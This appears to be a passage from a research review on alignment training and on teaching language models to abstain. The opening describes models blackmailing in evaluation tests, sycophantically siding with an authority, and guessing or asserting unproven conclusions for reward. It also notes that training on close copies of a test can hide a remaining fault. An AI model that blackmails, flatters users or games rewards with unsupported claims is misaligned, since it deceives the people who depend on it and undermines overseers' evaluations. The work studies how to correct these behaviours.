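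The advice data worked as well as a similar-dilemma dataset 28 times its size, even though it looked nothing like the tests. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, without tools. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. In the final step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

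The two kinds of data also led to different results on a broader automated audit, which covered other forms of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to the original tests lowered the rate of misconduct on those tests but not on the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit. A developer who trains on close copies of a test can therefore lose the ability to detect a fault that is still there.

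Before models learned to hold conversations, Kutasov and colleagues also trained them on documents discussing the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. A large collection of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though they had little obvious connection to the blackmail test. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalized to different values, so such documents can change what a model learns from later demonstrations.

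The gains also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, one without the documents and three with them, and trained each on prompts where harmless behaviour was rewarded. The versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout. By contrast, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that a small-scale version of the company's usual alignment training barely reduced misbehaviour on these tests and soon stopped helping. That training used mostly ordinary conversations, and adding varied instructions and unused tools to prompts like these made reinforcement learning carry over somewhat better.

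These results come from one company's own models, all of which showed some good behaviour before the training. They still suggest another way to correct a model that always sides with the physics teacher. The developer could train it on conversations in which a user wonders whether to contradict a respected colleague, and the model explains why evidence should count for more than rank. The model never has to contradict the user in these conversations, so the developer would have to check whether it also learns to contradict users who are wrong.

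## Does this hold for teaching models to abstain?

A model abstains when it says that a question gives too little information, or that it doesn't know the answer. Many models can do this when the prompt tells them to, but guess when it doesn't. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that ordinary reinforcement learning selects against abstaining, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and an abstention never does. The resulting habit of guessing resembles always agreeing with the physics teacher. Researchers have tried to remove it with instructions, demonstrations and rewards.

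### Copying an instructed version of the model

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed only one training problem. In it, the price of a payphone call drops to 20 cents a minute after 16 minutes, and the model must give the cost of a 36-minute call. The problem leaves out the price of the first 16 minutes. Their method is a form of self-distillation, and each update has four steps:

1. The model writes 32 answers to the problem, with no instruction about abstaining.
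2. A frozen copy of the starting model gets the same problem, plus an instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't.
3. At every token of the 32 answers, the frozen copy computes its own probabilities for the next token.
4. The optimizer moves the model's probabilities towards the frozen copy's.

The loss for one token is

Σ_v P(v) × ln[P(v) / Q(v)]

where v runs over all possible tokens, P is the model's probability and Q is the instructed copy's. This is the KL divergence between the two. The method averages it over the tokens of each answer, so that long answers don't dominate, and then over the 32 answers. It needs no reward, no correct answer and no label marking the problem as unanswerable. Even if all 32 answers invent a price, the loss can be large, because the instructed copy would have written something else.

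Li and Gu made ten updates and tested the models on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions in mathematics, history and science. In the table, false abstention is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained. Only the rows marked "instruction" include the instruction at test time.

| Model and method | Correct abstention | Correct answers | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
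| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, payphone problem only | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, payphone problem only | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

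Both trained models abstained more often than the instructed copies they imitated. Perfect imitation would have given the 4B model 74.8% correct abstention and 0.6% false abstention, and training on the mixed problems came close to that. Ten updates on one problem probably overshot, making the model more likely to abstain in general because the training included no answerable problems to discourage it. The trade was still good, since correct abstention rose by 39 points and correct answers fell by 3.5. But further updates gradually raised false abstention on hard science questions. A 1.7B model peaked at 80.4% overall accuracy after four updates and fell to 73.1% by the tenth.

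Before training, the models could already identify the missing information in most unanswerable questions. In its written reasoning, the 4B model did so for 316 of the 404 questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those 316. One question asks for the total cost of six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour. The model wrote that the number and length of the sessions were missing, then assumed one hour a week and answered $750. After training, it identified the missing information in 356 questions and gave an unsupported answer to only 16 of them.

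Training on the complete payphone problem, with the first price restored, left correct abstention at 45.8%, so the missing information mattered. But it may not account for the whole effect, because training on an ordinary answerable problem about picking apples raised correct abstention to 60.9%, a rise over a third as large as the one from the incomplete payphone problem.

### Choosing problems by disagreement

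Li and Gu also use the loss to choose training problems. Before training, they draw four answers to each problem and compute the average disagreement with the instructed copy. A variance filter drops a problem when every answer is a guess, but selecting by average disagreement can keep it.

However, a high score doesn't guarantee a strong update. Suppose the reply about hot water can begin only with "Yes" or "No", and an instruction to check claims raises the chance of "No" from p to one half. The loss then pushes up the raw score of "No" by p(1 − p) times the difference between the log-odds of "No" with and without the instruction, which are 0 and ln[p/(1 − p)] respectively.

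| Chance of "No", uninstructed | Chance of "No", instructed | Reward variance | Disagreement | Push towards "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.64 | 0.045 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

When the model gives a token a probability of 0.0001, training pushes on it very weakly despite the large disagreement, because the loss weights each token by the model's own probability of writing it. Supervised fine-tuning on an honest answer from the instructed copy would push with a strength of nearly 1. The method probably works for abstention because the model's reasoning often reaches a point where abstaining is already fairly likely, such as after it remarks that a price is missing. A reply that opens with a confident "Yes" may never reach such a point.

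The table also shows a case the score misses. If the instructed copy also flatters the teacher, the disagreement is zero, so the prompt ranks last no matter how much the model needs to improve on it.

To test the score, Li and Gu ranked 599 unanswerable problems, picked six from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and trained a separate copy of the 4B model on each. The table also includes the payphone problem.

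| Rank | Score | Correct abstention | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.341 | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 0.310 | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| 299 | 0.091 | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| 300 | 0.091 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| 541 (payphone) | 0.043 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| 598 | 0.022 | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| 599 | 0.018 | 47.3% | 66.7% |

Overall accuracy in the six runs followed the ranking exactly, but the payphone problem, ranked 541st, produced higher accuracy than any of them. Including it lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.64. Accuracy for the four highest-ranked problems also differs by only about two points, which could be chance. The score may partly measure how obvious a flaw is. The top problem is a cake recipe followed by a question about how many emails Jack received, so the instructed copy's predictions can diverge from the start. In a long answer with one decisive token, averaging over all the tokens hides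 the divergence.

The score does seem able to screen out useless problems. Li and Gu attribute the two lowest scores to the instructed copy's reluctance to call those problems unanswerable, but both problems have answers as printed. One gives a triangle's angles as one, two and three times the smallest, so the largest is 90 degrees. The other asks for the smallest number of coins that meets certain conditions, which is 155 if the stated total includes the coins found later. These runs therefore don't show what happens when the instructed copy fails on a problem that is actually unanswerable.

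### Refusal examples and refusal rewards

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, had much less success with demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, starting with SFT on a stronger model's search sessions. When 10%, 20% or 30% of these sessions ended in a refusal, the trained agent refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of test questions. It still answered more than a third of the test questions wrongly. One possible reason is that the refusals in the examples didn't match the questions this agent would get wrong.

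They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing.

| Starting model | Reward for refusing | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% |
| No SFT | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| After SFT | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| After SFT | 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| After SFT | 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% |

Uniform failure can explain how a reward of 0.05 caused such a collapse. Suppose seven of eight samples give wrong answers and the eighth refuses. Under the standard GRPO formula, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. If one of the samples were correct, the refusal would score below the group average and training would discourage it. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search will often have no correct sample, so refusals can spread early. Once every sample refuses,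 there are no correct answers to restart learning.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the collapse by setting a separate reward for refusing each question. In their best setting, refusing earns 1 − p^0.2, where p is the agent's measured success rate on the question, with anything under 5% counted as 5%. Refusing therefore earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it never gets right. The method lowers these rewards when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises them when it refuses less. After SFT, this agent refused 19.2% of questions and answered 52.9% correctly, compared with 24.6% and 45.9% without SFT.

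SFT can also remove the behaviour that reinforcement learning is meant to reward. In another experiment, up to 30% of the reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable. After training, the agent without SFT refused 52.2% of test questions, but the agent that started with SFT refused only 1.8%. Its SFT examples had contained no refusals, and its refusal rate before reinforcement learning was 0.0%, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. Rewarding refusals on every question, as in the table, may have worked better because it gave rare refusals many more chances to be rewarded.

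### What a reward for abstaining can change

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when such rewards help. Let h be the probability that the model attempts an answer instead of abstaining. For GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the average push towards attempting is proportional to

h(1 − h) × (average reward for attempting − average reward for abstaining)

The difference in rewards sets the direction. But h(1 − h) is zero when the model always attempts an answer or always abstains, so even a very large reward can't produce the first abstention.

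"Uniform Failure in On-Policy Alignment Training and Data Selection" tests this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The starting model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining if the penalty is below about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up abstaining on almost every question in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering in the only run, probably because its accuracy improved before abstentions could take over.

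The same reward can also lead to different outcomes depending on the starting model. In a logic task, a model could earn a sure reward by claiming without proof that a conclusion follows from some rules. It could earn a larger reward by showing that the conclusion doesn't follow, but only if a checker accepted its work. Bottman and Oblomkov found that, on conclusions that don't follow, three runs from the original model ended 20–47% honest. Three runs from a model first trained with rewards only for checked answers ended 78–82% honest under the same reward.

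### Refusals the model hardly ever gives

In the unlearning study *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about a chosen subject, such as Stephen King, while still answering questions about similar subjects, such as J.K. Rowling. *RULE* reports that models rarely refuse questions about the chosen subject spontaneously, which leads to "uniformly negative rewards". Refusing these questions differs from admitting ignorance, because the model knows the answers. Ravikumar likewise separates refusals required by a policy from abstentions caused by uncertainty.

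The table shows how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. Lower scores are better for the subject it should refuse to discuss, and higher scores are better for other subjects.

| Training | Chosen subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, with an instruction to forget during sampling | 44.2 | 65.5 |
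| SFT on refusals | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| SFT on refusals, then reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 73.7 |

The instruction helped reinforcement learning get started, but doing SFT first worked better on both measures. This doesn't show that the loss in *AbstentionOPSD* would have failed here, because the instruction only changed which samples the reward could reinforce, whereas that loss directly trains the uninstructed model to match the instructed one.

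The rewards also weren't quite uniform, because half the reward was for refusing and half for mentioning the subject's name. Even if the model never refused, an ordinary answer that named Stephen King would score higher than one that didn't. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach the model to repeat the name while still answering the question.

### Saying what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, wanted a model to abstain and explain what information was missing. Their prompts always allowed "I don't know". On unanswerable questions, the model received 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for a correct explanation, in addition to a reward for following the required format. It lost 1 for abstaining on an answerable question. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on unanswerable questions.

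| Method | Abstains | Abstains and explains correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| SFT | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Allowing the model to abstain produced enough abstentions for reinforcement learning to reinforce, but correct explanations were much scarcer. Training used groups of five samples, and at the untrained model's average rates, 61% of groups would contain no abstention and 97% would contain no correct explanation. The judge used in training was also strict, accepting 61 of 174 sampled explanations, while a stronger judge accepted 153.

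The model could already explain, since it did so without any training when given a few examples in the prompt. SFT on about 4,600 examples made correct explanations common enough for the larger reward to matter. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether samples generated with examples in the prompt could replace that SFT stage.

### How many of these are uniform failures?

Most of these studies began with a low success rate, not uniform failure. The table shows the chance that all eight samples for a question would lack the behaviour if every question had the average rate. The actual shares of questions where all eight samples lack it are probably higher.

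| Behaviour | Starting rate | Chance that all eight lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining, Qwen3-4B (Li and Gu) | 47.0% | 0.6% |
| Abstaining, Qwen2.5-3B (Liang and colleagues) | 9.4% | 45% |
| Explaining what is missing, Qwen2.5-3B (Liang and colleagues) | 0.6% | 95% |
| Refusing, search agent after SFT without refusals (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.0% | over 99% |

The unlearning study probably comes closest to uniform failure, but it doesn't report a starting refusal rate. The search agent also comes close after SFT, though it still learned to refuse when every refusal earned a reward. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment, the runs that collapsed became unanimous through training.

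*AbstentionOPSD* offers only slight evidence about uniform failure. The 4B model abstained on none of ten symbolic-formula problems before training and on all ten afterward. But Li and Gu sampled each problem only once, and ten failures to abstain are compatible with an average abstention rate as high as 26%. A better test would use problems on which the uninstructed model guesses in all 1,000 samples but the instructed copy usually abstains. Researchers could then compare the self-distillation loss with SFT on the instructed copy's abstentions. If self-distillation's push toward abstaining shrinks with the uninstructed model's chance of abstaining, SFT should teach abstention much faster on these problems.
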